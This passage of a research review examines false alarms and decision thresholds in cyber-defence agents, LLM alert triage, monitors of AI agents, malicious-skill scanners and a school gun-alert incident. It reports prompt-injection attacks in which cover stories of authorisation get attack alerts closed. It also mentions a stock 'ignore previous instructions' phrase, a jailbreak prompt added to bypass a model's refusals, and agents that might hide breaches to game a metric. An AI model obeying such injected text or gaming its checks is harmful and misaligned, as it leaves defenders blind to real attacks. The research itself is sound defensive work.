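Assigning a penalty to every action and every compromised machine requires a lot of guesswork. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* compared such *dense* rewards with *sparse* ones, which an agent receives only in a few situations. One sparse reward in MiniCAGE gives +1 for each turn in which no machine is compromised and the attacker is still among the user machines. A second version adds a penalty of 1 when the attacker disrupts the operational server. Neither version penalizes the agent for restoring a machine.

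| Average per 100-turn episode | Sparse, positive only | Sparse, with penalty | Standard CAGE rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restorations | 66 | 75 | 86 |
| Of user machines | 63 | 63 | 16 |
| Of enterprise servers | 3 | 5 | 57 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
| Machines compromised at a time | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| The same, in the worst 5% of episodes | 3.11 | 2.93 | 2.02 |

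The study compared agents trained with different rewards by counting compromised machines during each turn as well as at its end, so that an agent couldn't hide a breach by repairing it before the turn ended. Agents trained with sparse rewards did slightly better on average by this measure. They also restored fewer machines, even though they weren't penalized for restoring, because they mostly kept the attacker away from the servers.

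Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards can produce agents that use costly actions sparingly and take fewer risks, but the claim about risk doesn't hold in MiniCAGE. In their worst episodes, the agents with sparse rewards let the attacker control more machines and allowed more disruption of the operational server, which is the most serious failure in the challenge. Bates and colleagues acknowledge these results and suggest that better training settings might improve them.

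Agents didn't use restoration sparingly in every setting, either. The study also used Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator in which the attacker strikes on 90% of turns and always succeeds. When the attacker moved first in each turn, agents with the best sparse rewards restored a machine on all 100 turns, while agents with a dense reward that subtracted 0.5 for each restoration did so on 81. The agents with sparse rewards therefore restored a machine needlessly on the 10% of turns when the attacker did nothing, as Elkan's rule predicts when a false alarm carries no penalty.

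When the defender moved first and could place decoys, agents with the purely positive reward restored machines less than once per 100 turns, while agents with the dense reward did so about 41 times. Decoys also carried no penalty under the sparse reward, and placing one almost every turn stopped all attacks in most networks. Agents will use whichever unpenalized action works best, so how often they restore machines depends on whether they have a better alternative.

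Sparse rewards can also be too rare to learn from. *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) found this when the defender moved first but had no decoys. The network could then be uncompromised only on turns when the attacker did nothing, so the agent seldom received its reward. In a network of 50 machines, the attacker held an average of 12.7 machines against agents trained with the sparse reward and 8.3 against agents trained with a dense one.

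### Harmless activity in the simulators

An agent can mistake harmless activity for an attack only if its training includes harmless activity. The 2023 study describes each episode as a contest between two actors, an attacker and a defender. When the researchers made the attacker inactive, the agents always scored 0. Any restoration would have lowered the score by a point, so the agents must not have restored any machines. But the network had no activity that could have looked like an attack. In the Yawning Titan experiments, the agent's input even included which machines were compromised.

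These experiments therefore measure how readily an agent acts against a real attacker, but provide almost no evidence of how it would treat an administrator working at 3 a.m. Some versions of CAGE include simulated users who cause false positives. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) call such users essential to modelling network defence, although the common framing of the task may leave them out. In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a guide based on a workshop with 25 specialists, they warn that an agent trained without these users may defend the network well while badly disrupting normal traffic.

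A direct test would train agents under several different penalties for restoring a machine, in a network with both attackers and ordinary users. The evaluator would then count how often each agent restored a machine that only ordinary users had touched. If some of those users behaved in ways that resemble an attack, such as scanning the network for faults, the test would also show whether the agents respond to unusual behaviour or to better evidence of a break-in.

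### Suspicion outside the training task

None of these experiments tests whether security training makes a model more suspicious in other situations, and most of the agents couldn't be tested for this. The ransomware detector takes as input 103 numbers about a program, and a CAGE agent takes the state of a small network, so neither can judge a person's motives in a story.

Canale's triage model is a language model, so a researcher could test it for hostile attribution. The researcher could give it ambiguous stories, like the one about the whistleblower Dr Bauer, before and after its security training, and ask how likely it is that the person meant harm. Comparing it with a second model, trained for as long on a task unrelated to security, would show whether any change came from the security content or just from more training.

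The existing evidence doesn't settle which way the result would go. GRPO made Canale's model readier to close alerts, even for attack types that were absent from training. This suggests that a change in readiness can spread at least within one task, but the change was towards less suspicion. Dong and colleagues' results are mixed. A model's caution on one task didn't predict its caution on another, yet the effect of steering carried over between tasks.

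## Tests of alert-triage agents on labelled attacks

An evaluator who knows which alerts came from attacks can count an agent's misses as well as its false alarms. In the two most detailed tests of this kind, language models erred mostly towards trust, closing many alerts from real attacks and passing on few harmless ones. Two other tests found models that erred towards suspicion.

### Empty searches and missed attacks

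Tsegai and colleagues built their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, from four days of recorded activity that included a multi-stage attack. They compared five ways of organising an agent that searches the logs before it dismisses or escalates an alert, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (April 2025). The table shows the agents' errors on the 1,247 alerts, with some counts calculated from published rates.

| How the agent works | Attacks missed (of 225) | False alarms (of 1,022) | d' | c |
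|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt: up to three searches, then a decision | 91 (40.4%) | 1 | 3.34 | +1.43 |
| Self-Consistency: three investigations and a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 | 2.65 | +1.43 |
| ReAct: each search result guides the next search | 116 (51.6%) | 15 | 2.14 | +1.11 |
| Self-Refine: criticises and revises its own decision | 115 (51.1%) | 65 | 1.50 | +0.78 |
| Chain-of-Verification: writes and answers checking questions | 158 (70.2%) | 69 | 0.96 | +1.01 |

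All five criteria are positive, so every agent leaned towards dismissing alerts. Direct-Prompt behaved as if it needed a 96% chance of attack before escalating. That estimate is based on a single false alarm, but with three it would still be about 90%.

Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. When none of ReAct's searches returned a record, it dismissed 98.6% of the attacks, compared with 30.3% when at least one search did. For Direct-Prompt the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. An empty result may mean only that the agent searched for the wrong name or time window.

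In this benchmark, the agents were wrong to treat an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. Across all five agents, investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks. Attacks therefore made up 18.4% of these dismissed alerts, slightly more than their 18.0% share of all alerts.

The agents may have taken the empty searches as evidence of innocence, which would be the opposite of agent A's error. Or they may have correctly estimated the chance of attack at about 18% but required a much higher probability before escalating. The decisions alone can't distinguish these explanations. Empty searches can't explain every miss, since the agents found at least one record in 391 of the 602 attacks they missed.

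Dismissal ends an investigation, so an agent should be surer of its evidence before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. Four of the five agents did the opposite. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation, although it attempted about as many searches in both cases.

Agents made more errors after being asked to check their own work. With Self-Refine, the agent corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones, mostly by escalating harmless alerts. Its false alarms rose from 8 to 65, and it caught six fewer attacks. With Chain-of-Verification, the agent corrected 25 decisions but changed 132 correct ones to wrong ones, missing 54 attacks it had caught before the check. In most of the Self-Refine reversals, the agent had found no new records and had only reinterpreted the old ones.

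The five agents together escalated 199 of the 225 attacks, so the logs contained enough evidence to catch most of them. A company could run all five and escalate every alert that at least one of them escalates, but it would also escalate 143 harmless alerts.

ALERT-BENCH is a weak test of hostile attribution. Most of its harmless alerts concern ordinary events, including 433 successful logins to an email server, and few resemble the administrator's 3 a.m. copy of a database, so the agents' low false-alarm rates don't show how they would treat harmless activity that looks like an attack.

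### Demanding more evidence to close an alert

Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, which divides the work between several agents. A Strategist chooses the searches and commits to a verdict. An Adversary sees the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for errors and gaps. A Judge then makes the final decision or orders another round of searches.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate an alert, and either evidence of a harmless explanation or a sufficiently thorough investigation to close one. The Strategist and the Judge are told that a missed attack is substantially worse than a needless escalation, and that finding no related events is not enough to show that an alert is harmless.

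On the same 1,247 alerts, with the same model, AIDA missed seven attacks (3.1%) and raised 12 false alarms. It escalated 18.4% of the alerts, slightly more than the share that were attacks. Its sensitivity (d') was 4.13 and its criterion (c) was +0.20, which is equivalent to escalating an alert when the probability of an attack is above about 34%. On average, it made more than twice as many searches before closing an alert (4.79) as before escalating one (2.27).

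The argument between the agents reduced false alarms but did not cause the fall in misses. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time on a harmless alert that the Strategist had wanted to escalate. Without these reversals, the system would have caught the same 218 attacks but raised 43 false alarms instead of 12. In a separate test on 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50 of 54 attacks, as many as the full system.

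One of the overturned verdicts looks like hostile attribution. The Strategist saw seven successful email logins by one person within three minutes, judged them an attack with 95% confidence, and added that nothing had yet established a harmless explanation. The Adversary noted that there were no failed logins or connections from outside the company, and that an email program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. An agent that has learned to distrust missing evidence can end up treating activity as hostile until it sees evidence that the activity is harmless. In this case, the separate review corrected the error.

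AIDA's instructions may account for much of its performance, but the study doesn't isolate their effect. The instructions include a warning that for scans and other one-step events, the alert itself is often the only evidence. That advice suits this benchmark very well. Two detection rules for failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so a filter that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attacks with no false alarms, a better result than AIDA's. The researchers had also adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording.

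AIDA did about as well on a second recording with different attacks, which is better evidence. It caught 19 of 20 attacks and raised two false alarms among 317 harmless alerts, for a d' of 4.14. The Strategist dismissed the remaining attack after searching for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan and finding only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge saw the same incomplete evidence and agreed.

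Suppose a working security centre receives 100,000 alerts, of which ten are attacks. If its error rates stayed the same, AIDA would catch nearly all ten and raise about 1,170 false alarms. Direct-Prompt would catch six and raise about 100. AIDA would raise about 290 more false alarms for each extra attack it caught, which many companies would accept. At about 11 cents an alert, AIDA would cost roughly $11,000 to run.

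### Closing alerts in a simulated company

Canale measured triage as the last step in a longer chain, after detectors had combined weak signals into alerts. One attack can produce several alerts, so closing one of them may do no harm. The study therefore also counted detected attacks that had no alert left open after triage.

In the main test, the detectors found 39 of 73 attacks and produced 114 alerts. Of these alerts, 59 showed the model part of an attack and 49 were false alarms. Under the strict rule in the table, the model could close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the detectors' risk score was below 0.9.

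| Triage model | Attack alerts closed (of 59) | False alarms passed on (of 49) | Detected attacks lost (of 39) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31 | 4 | 17 (44%) | 1.33 | +0.73 |
| The same, with the strict rule | 17 | 11 | 11 (28%) | 1.32 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 4 | 21 | 5 | 12 (31%) | 1.64 | +0.45 |

Without the strict rule, the models closed about 90% of the false alarms but also left 31% to 44% of the detected attacks with no alert. The rule moved Flash-Lite's criterion almost to zero without changing its sensitivity, so it only changed the threshold. Gemini 4 distinguished attacks from false alarms somewhat better than Flash-Lite, but it also leaned towards closing alerts.

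Without tables showing who owned which device and who was on call, Flash-Lite's final detection rate fell from 30% to 21% of all attacks, with no change in false alarms. When Canale let it investigate with tools, its detection rate rose to 47%, but false alarms rose from 2.7 to 18.7 a day.

The models also accepted innocent explanations too readily. Canale used an automated attacker that wrote text into fields a real attacker could control, saw the triage verdict and tried again. Direct orders such as "ignore previous instructions" rarely worked. Cover stories worked much better, such as a note that the SRE team, which keeps the company's systems running, had authorised a program for an urgent fix. Of the attack alerts that Flash-Lite had not already closed, the attacker got 22% closed at the first attempt and 56% within eight. For Gemini 4, the figure was 17% at the first attempt and still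 17% after four. These models treated a claim of authorisation as reassuring, whereas the student defenders who made such claims were refused more often.

### A policy that decides before the model

Canale concluded that a language model should not make the final decision on which alerts to close, and built a pipeline that limits what it can decide. Rare, severe signals go straight to analysts. Other signals contribute to a risk score, and alerts that score 0.9 or more also go straight to analysts. The model decides only the remaining alerts, and it can close one only if it states a confidence of at least 0.9.

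In three simulated companies, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. The policy sent 102 of these to analysts regardless of the model's output, so the output mattered only for the other 25. Gemini 4 missed none of those 25 and reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

The model had not become much better at recognising attacks. It still closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but at least one other alert from each of those attacks reached an analyst. The pipeline produces several alerts per attack because its detectors treat accounts and machines as more suspicious when they are connected to a suspicious one. On one of the simulated companies, Gemini 4 escalated at least one alert for 67% of all attacks with these detectors and 37% with the simpler ones, with the same number of false alarms.

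Zero losses out of 25 is also compatible with a true loss rate of up to 11%. When Canale ran the pipeline on three new simulated companies, false alarms stayed at 5.8 a day, but the model lost four attacks. Two of the four were of types that Canale had added after tuning the detection rules. In the original three companies, the whole pipeline had found only 14 of 81 attacks of those newer types, compared with 113 of 128 attacks of other types. The detectors had missed the rest, so the model never saw them and a cautious triage policy could not have caught them.

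The confidence limit had no effect on Canale's fine-tuned model because the model's stated confidence was always 0.9. When used in place of Gemini 4, the model missed 15 of the 25 attacks after one pass through its training examples. After a second pass it missed none, but let through 10.2 false alarms a day.

### Models that see too many attacks

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIABench, a set of security investigations that includes 135 alerts to triage. The agent receives each alert with a file of recorded network traffic and has to decide whether the alert is a true or false positive. The table combines results from the benchmark's two data sources. GPT-5 raised no false alarms, so its d' and c use the same correction as Zhou's.

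| Model | Real attacks dismissed (of 55) | False alarms accepted as real (of 80) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 34 | 1.25 | −0.43 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 | 12 | 2.49 | −0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 7 | 3.45 | −0.37 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 4.04 | +0.48 |

GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the four models, accepted 34 of the 80 false alarms as real threats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted seven, but GPT-4o-mini's criterion is only slightly lower, so the two differ mainly in sensitivity. GPT-4o-mini accepted so many because it was mildly inclined towards suspicion and poor at reading the traffic. GPT-5 leaned away from suspicion. Its instructions differed slightly from the other models' because Jajodia and colleagues added a jailbreak prompt after it sometimes refused the benchmark's tasks on policy grounds.

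False alarms may also be common on records from working companies. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) reports false-positive rates on such records of 24.9% to 29.8% for single agents and 14.2% for a team of specialised agents. The team escalates an alert if any specialist would, which should raise false alarms if nothing else changes, so a lower rate would suggest better use of evidence. But the paper describes the rate as "computed on non-actionable predictions", which could also mean the share of closed alerts that were real threats. It gives no separate miss rate that would settle the question.

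In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) tested a related judgement, how urgently a company should fix a known software flaw. They put 384 flaws to four inexpensive models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, using 12 styles of prompt and three fictional organisations, including a power plant. They ran each combination three times, making 165,888 queries in total. For each flaw, the model judged whether attackers were already using it, whether they could automate the attack, how much technical damage it could do and how badly the organisation would suffer. A fixed decision tree turned the four answers into one of four ratings, from "Track" (no action for now) to "Act" (fix immediately).

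All four models rated urgency too high more often than too low, and all except Gemini rated it too high more often than they got it right. Gemini was correct in about 54% of its answers and too high in about 29%, but it rated urgency too low more often than the others did.

This doesn't establish a bias towards alarm, because most of the flaws had a reference rating of "Track", the lowest of the four, and so couldn't be under-rated. A model that chose ratings at random would over-rate three-quarters of those flaws. The models' agreement with the reference ratings for a high-risk organisation was only 0.06 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. As with code review, over-rating a flaw isn't in itself hostile attribution, although one of the four questions concerns attackers' behaviour.

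### Why the tests disagree

Stronger models usually miss fewer attacks and raise fewer false alarms, but strength doesn't determine which error a model tends to make. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with five open models on the same 300 alerts and the same instructions. Gemma 4 31B missed none of the 54 attacks and escalated 31 of the 246 harmless alerts, a criterion of about −0.61. GPT-OSS 120B missed 21 attacks and escalated only five harmless alerts, a criterion of about +0.88. Qwen3.5 9B, much smaller than either, missed four attacks and raised one false alarm. Since only the model changed, these opposite tendencies must come from the models.

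Differences in the evidence available to the agent probably explain much of the contrast between ALERT-BENCH and SIABench. In SIABench the agent always has a traffic file that covers the alert. For 100 of the 135 alerts, the traffic comes from a collection that records attacks and harmless activity in separate files, so little in a file contradicts the correct answer. An ALERT-BENCH agent has to find its own evidence and may find none. A model that knows little about network traffic can still see something suspicious in a full file, but no model can in an empty search result.

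The share of attacks can't explain the direction of the errors in these tests. Attacks made up 18% of the alerts in ALERT-BENCH, 41% in SIABench and more than half in Canale's simulation, yet the models in the simulation leaned towards trust. The share does affect whether a given criterion is a mistake. In Canale's simulation, Flash-Lite in effect closed alerts with up to a 76% chance of being an attack, which is hard to defend. If only one alert in 100 were an attack, the same criterion would close alerts with up to a 2.6% chance, which would suit a company where missing an attack is nearly 40 times as bad as a false alarm.

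The studies also worded their prompts differently. SIABench uses a neutral question about whether the alert is a true or false positive, AIDA's instructions stress the harm of a missed attack, and Al Haddad and colleagues asked models to imagine protecting a power plant. Litvak's phishing experiment showed that a prompt can move a model's criterion a long way, including that of GPT-4o-mini, which accepted so many false alarms in SIABench. None of these triage studies varied the wording while keeping the model, alerts and evidence the same, so it is unknown how much of their disagreement comes from wording.

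### Showing analysts a threshold based on costs

Analysts also have alarm thresholds, which the numbers they see may influence. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* proposes showing analysts a calibrated probability, a marker of uncertainty and a recommendation that weighs missed attacks against false alarms. The display uses a threshold of 9.1%, which follows from treating a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm.

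The study used two ordinary classifiers and a public collection of network traffic to simulate three displays. The first shows only the classifier's verdict at a 50% cut-off. The second shows its raw confidence, and the simulation assumes that analysts escalate only alerts above 70%. The third is the proposed display, and the simulated analysts always follow its recommendation.

| Classifier and display | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
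|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, verdict only | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression, raw confidence | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression, cost-based | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest, verdict only | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest, raw confidence | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest, cost-based | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

For the random forest, the cost-based display reduced the total cost by 93% compared with the verdict alone. It led to 27,323 fewer misses and 5,973 more false alarms, so about 82% of the newly escalated alerts were attacks. These alerts had scored below the 50% cut-off, so fewer than half would have been attacks if the scores had been accurate. The classifier had badly underestimated how likely they were to be attacks, so even a company that considered the two errors equally bad would have gained from the change.

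The uncertainty marker had no effect on these results. It was supposed to make analysts escalate doubtful alerts even when the probability was below the 9.1% threshold, but it applied only to probabilities between 45% and 55%, which were already far above that threshold.

No analysts took part, so the simulation shows what would happen if people obeyed each display perfectly. The paper describes a future experiment with 40 participants, including 15 practitioners, who would triage the same alerts with all three displays. It could show whether people accept a recommendation to investigate an alert that is probably harmless, and whether they still accept such recommendations after a long run of false alarms.

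## Records and incidents from deployed systems

Records from deployed systems can show that a system raises many false alarms, but they can seldom show that its threshold is wrong. Tsegai and colleagues knew which 225 of their alerts came from attacks, so they could count every miss. A company's records show how many alarms its analysts investigated and how many turned out to be real, but they don't include attacks that raised no alarm. Without a count of those misses, nobody can calculate d' or c, and the true base rate is usually unknown.

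People usually discover a missed attack only after it has done damage. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) recounts the 2013 theft of customers' card details from the American retailer Target. Software that Target had bought for $1.6 million detected the intruders' malware. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who ignored it. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. According to the paper, most security centres avoid automatic responses because false alarms have made them distrust their tools. If nobody had noticed the theft, Target's records would presumably have listed the alarm as one that needed no action.

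### What "99% false positives" refers to

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security practitioners, then interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres, five of them in Britain. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools frequently raise false positives and two disagreed. Five agreed that the tools frequently miss attacks, six disagreed and nine were neutral. These answers are what one would expect from people who see false alarms every day but rarely learn of missed attacks.

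The 99% in the title is an estimate one lead analyst made in conversation about the alarms at one centre. The survey answers varied widely. One respondent reported that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another reported 50 in 200.

Some interviewees objected to calling these alarms false. One said that most came from "benign triggers", the term that Tsegai and colleagues also use when a rule correctly matches legitimate activity. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java will raise many alarms at a company that knowingly runs old software and has accepted the risk. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% consists mostly of benign triggers, and that the term "false positive" wrongly suggests a broken tool. But they didn't sort a sample of alarms into the two kinds, and they base their estimate of the share on what a few interviewees said.

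The distinction is also blurry in practice. One centre had a customer that sold a drop-leaf table, and every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the customer's database, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The rule matched the words it was written to match, but it was a poor rule, like a guard model that reacts to the word "ignore". The analysts couldn't switch it off without also losing alarms for real attacks of that kind.

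In other cases the analysts were missing a fact, as agent C was. One team investigated a large flow of data from a customer to another company before learning that the customer had recently bought that company. Another team investigated strange network traffic that came from a newly installed security tool. Nobody had told them about the tool, and the networking team sitting next to them didn't know about it either.

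Analysts' incentives affect how many alarms they pass on. Some work for contractors that monitor other companies' networks. One engineer said that most such analysts are "afraid not to raise" suspicious events with the customer, and others mentioned fines. If the contractor is blamed for a missed attack while the customer pays for investigations, a low alarm threshold can suit the contractor but not the customer. Some centres instead judge analysts by how many tickets they close, which rewards dismissing alarms. An AI agent trained to imitate analysts' past decisions would learn the biases created by either incentive along with the analysts' skill.

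This evidence concerns detection rules and the people who work with them more than it concerns AI. Only two of the 20 survey respondents used tools based on machine learning. Alahmadi and colleagues also recruited the centres through existing contacts, mostly in the security industry.

More recent field data suggest another problem with learning from analysts' decisions. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) tested 12 employees of a security operations centre on real alarms from their workplace. They judged correctly whether an alarm pointed to a real security problem in 83% of cases, but could rarely give a correct justification. With so few people, and no split between misses and false alarms, little can be inferred from the 83% about how much evidence they needed to call an alarm real. The weak justifications matter more for training, because a record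 of closed alerts may contain mostly correct verdicts but poor reasons. An agent that learns to write explanations from such a record could learn wrong ones.

### False alarms from monitors that watch AI agents

Developers also use AI monitors that read another AI agent's *trajectory*, the record of its actions and their results, and raise an alarm if the behaviour seems unsafe. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) checked such alarms against the correct labels, using trajectories from benchmarks rather than from deployed agents.

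| Monitor | Benchmark | Alarms | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (2B) | ATBench | 76 | 44 | 57.9% |
| AgentDoG 1.5 (2B) | ATBench | 56 | 30 | 53.6% |
| AgentDoG (4B) | TraceSafe | 269 | 122 | 45.4% |
| StepGuard (4B) | TraceSafe | 109 | 43 | 39.4% |
| Granite Guardian (2B) | Agent-SafetyBench | 1,627 | 425 | 26.1% |
| AgentDoG (4B) | Agent-SafetyBench | 2,427 | 213 | 8.8% |

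On ATBench and TraceSafe together, 239 of 510 alarms were false. Yan and colleagues call this a high false-positive rate, but it is the share of alarms that are false, which depends on how common unsafe behaviour is in the benchmark (the base rate). With the same AgentDoG monitor, 45.4% of alarms were false on TraceSafe and 8.8% on Agent-SafetyBench. The benchmarks' tasks also differ, so the base rate may not explain the whole gap.

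Yan and colleagues suggest that monitors raise so many false alarms partly because their developers choose permissive thresholds, but stricter thresholds would not have helped much here. The researchers ranked the 510 alarms within each setting by the monitor's score. The fifth rated least dangerous contained 50 false alarms and 54 real ones, while a random fifth would have contained about 49 false alarms. Raising the cut-off would therefore have discarded real alarms about as fast as false ones, because the scores carry almost no information about which flagged cases are real. The monitors may still separate plainly safe behaviour from plainly dangerous behaviour, since this comparison leaves out the trajectories that passed without an alarm.

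A second check by a general language model did little better. Qwen2.5-7B reviewed each flagged trajectory along with the task and the safety policy, and the 20% of trajectories it rated safest also contained 50 false alarms.

Yan and colleagues then trained a separate model to rank the alarms, using unlabelled alarms and, for each setting, 40 trajectories that were known to be safe and had raised no alarm. These safe examples are a biased sample because the monitor had accepted them, whereas a false alarm is a safe trajectory that the monitor flagged. A model that only looked for alarms resembling these examples could repeat the monitor's mistakes. To compensate, the researchers shifted the safe examples' internal representations towards the boundary between accepted and flagged trajectories, and reduced the training pressure to rank plausible false alarms as unsafe.

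Of the 27 alarms that the new model ranked as most likely to be false, about 23 were false, compared with 17 for the best earlier method and 12 for the monitors' own scores. In the top fifth of the ranking, 65 of 104 alarms were false, so a company that automatically dismissed the whole group would lose 39 real alarms. Yan and colleagues propose using the ranking only to decide the order in which people review alarms, and they leave every alarm in force.

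### An installation command that looked like an attack

Agents such as Claude Code can load *skills*, packages of instructions and programs that anyone can publish. Some are malicious, so companies scan them before installation. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) tested existing scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills from public collections, then built their own scanner. It gives a group of language-model agents the skill's text, any matches from a large set of detection rules, and a record of what happened when another agent tried the skill in a sandbox. The table also shows results with some of this evidence removed. Its d' and c values are calculated from the counts.

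| Scanner | Malicious skills missed (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 54 | 17 | 0.12 | +0.51 |
| YARA rules | 7 | 49 | 0.45 | −1.13 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 7 | 33 | 1.23 | −0.74 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 12 | 40 | 0.61 | −0.73 |
| New system, skill text only | 26 | 21 | 0.84 | −0.03 |
| New system, text and rule matches | 52 | 3 | 1.26 | +1.02 |
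| New system, text and sandbox record | 17 | 5 | 2.18 | +0.29 |
| New system, all evidence | 12 | 5 | 2.42 | +0.17 |

Ordinary development work and attacks both involve downloading programs, reading passwords and contacting outside services. The YARA rules fired an average of 106 times on harmless skills and 60 times on malicious ones, so counting suspicious features was a misleading way to measure intent.

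The sandbox record made the largest difference, raising the new system's sensitivity from 0.84 to 2.18. This suggests that the agents judging the text alone had too little evidence. The Cisco comparison is less informative about scanner design because the language model in that test had 8 billion parameters, while the new system's main model had 122 billion.

The new system still flagged five harmless skills, and Truong-Le and colleagues examined one, called research-lookup. Its setup instructions include a command that downloads a script from a vendor's website and runs it immediately. Malware often does this, but so do many legitimate installers. The skill also reads an API key, which works like a password for an online service, and sends it to OpenRouter, the service the key is for. The system labelled the skill malware with a score of 92 out of 100.

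The system's report in this case already contained the innocent explanation. One finding described the installation command as a benign setup step, with 100% confidence, and another put the sandbox risk score at 27.5, below the cut-off of 35. But the report also listed the same command as remote code execution, with 92% confidence, and the use of the key as data theft, with 90% confidence. The final verdict followed these hostile readings. This is closer to hostile attribution in the strict sense than most errors by trained detectors, because the system identified a legitimate purpose and still reached a hostile verdict. This is one case, and Truong-Le and colleagues don't claim that the other four had the same cause.

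A few of the flagged skills labeled "harmless" could really be malicious, because nobody independently checked 200 of the 300 skills with that label in the full collection from which the test set came. Running a downloaded script is also risky even if the skill's author means well, since an attacker who took over the vendor's website could change the script. A scanner would be right to warn of this risk, but calling the skill malware implies that its author meant harm.

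Malicious skills made up 57% of the test. If ten skills in 1,000 were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, the full system would catch eight or nine of them and flag about 83 harmless ones.

### A gun alert at Kenwood High School

On October 20, 2025, armed police handcuffed a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after an AI system flagged him as possibly carrying a gun. He had a bag of Doritos. The system, made by Omnilert, searches images from thousands of school cameras for firearms. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official procedure and timeline.

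Under the procedure, trained safety staff review each alert and either validate it, in which case they notify the police, or cancel it. Other staff receive the alerts and cancellations only for information. Events that evening went differently:

- At 7:04 p.m. Omnilert issued the alert.
- By 7:06 two school safety officials and a member of the county police had reviewed it and cancelled it.
- At 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, that officer called the local precinct.
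- At 7:23 the first officer arrived, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

The student told Griffin (2025), a reporter, that he had put the empty bag in his pocket minutes before several officers pointed their guns at him and ordered him to the ground. They handcuffed him, searched him, and found only the bag.

The principal had not seen the cancellation. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings in November. The principal had opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. Investigators noted that someone zooming in on a phone could miss a cancellation that arrived as a separate text. The principal noticed it only after trying to reach the safety staff and hearing from the police that they had already cleared the grounds.

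Accounts differ on why the software classified a harmless image as a possible gun. A company spokesman, quoted in Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun*, blamed the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way the student held it. The Inspector General attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip or pocket, and said the system had not detected the bag itself as a threat.

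### Model, threshold or people?

The model made the kind of error that the procedure existed to catch. Three people caught it within two minutes, so the image, or the video around it, apparently contained enough evidence for trained reviewers. The principal looked at the same event and was still worried enough to call for help, which suggests that the case wasn't obvious to everyone.

It is harder to say whether the threshold was too low. The Baltimore Banner reports that staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, of which fewer than 1% required a call to the police. That resembles the lead analyst's 99%, and it could be reasonable. If a false alert takes only a minute of a reviewer's time and a missed gun could lead to deaths, the best threshold is very low. But this assumes that nobody acts on an alert after it is cancelled. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, ten of them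 in the police department. If even one cancelled alert in 1,000 leads to an armed response, thousands of alerts will produce several. The threshold should then be higher to account for the harm of those encounters. Nobody can work out the best threshold without knowing how many guns the system misses.

The police were called because staff mishandled the alert. The principal acted on an alert sent only for information, and the school officer passed it on after the safety office had closed it. The description also changed along the way. The software had flagged an image that might show a gun, and reviewers had rejected the alert, but the police responded to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The report omitted the uncertainty and described a person as suspicious, although the software had flagged only a possible gun.

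School officials said the system had worked as intended. A county councilman and former fire chief told The Baltimore Banner that serious accidents have "multiple failure points", which seems a better description. The Inspector General recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training senior staff and police twice a year. Investigators could not confirm the district's account of its earlier training because the district produced no attendance records. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained administrators and its police partners in November.

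The Inspector General also concluded that the software showed no bias, because it analyzes a moving object and not a person's race or gender. The student is Black, and his grandfather still believes that race played a part. Software that doesn't use race as an input could still raise more false alarms for darker-skinned students if, for example, poor light made their hands harder to distinguish from what they held. Testing for this would require comparing false-alarm rates between groups of students. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have reported a group of white students, which a test of the software couldn't answer.
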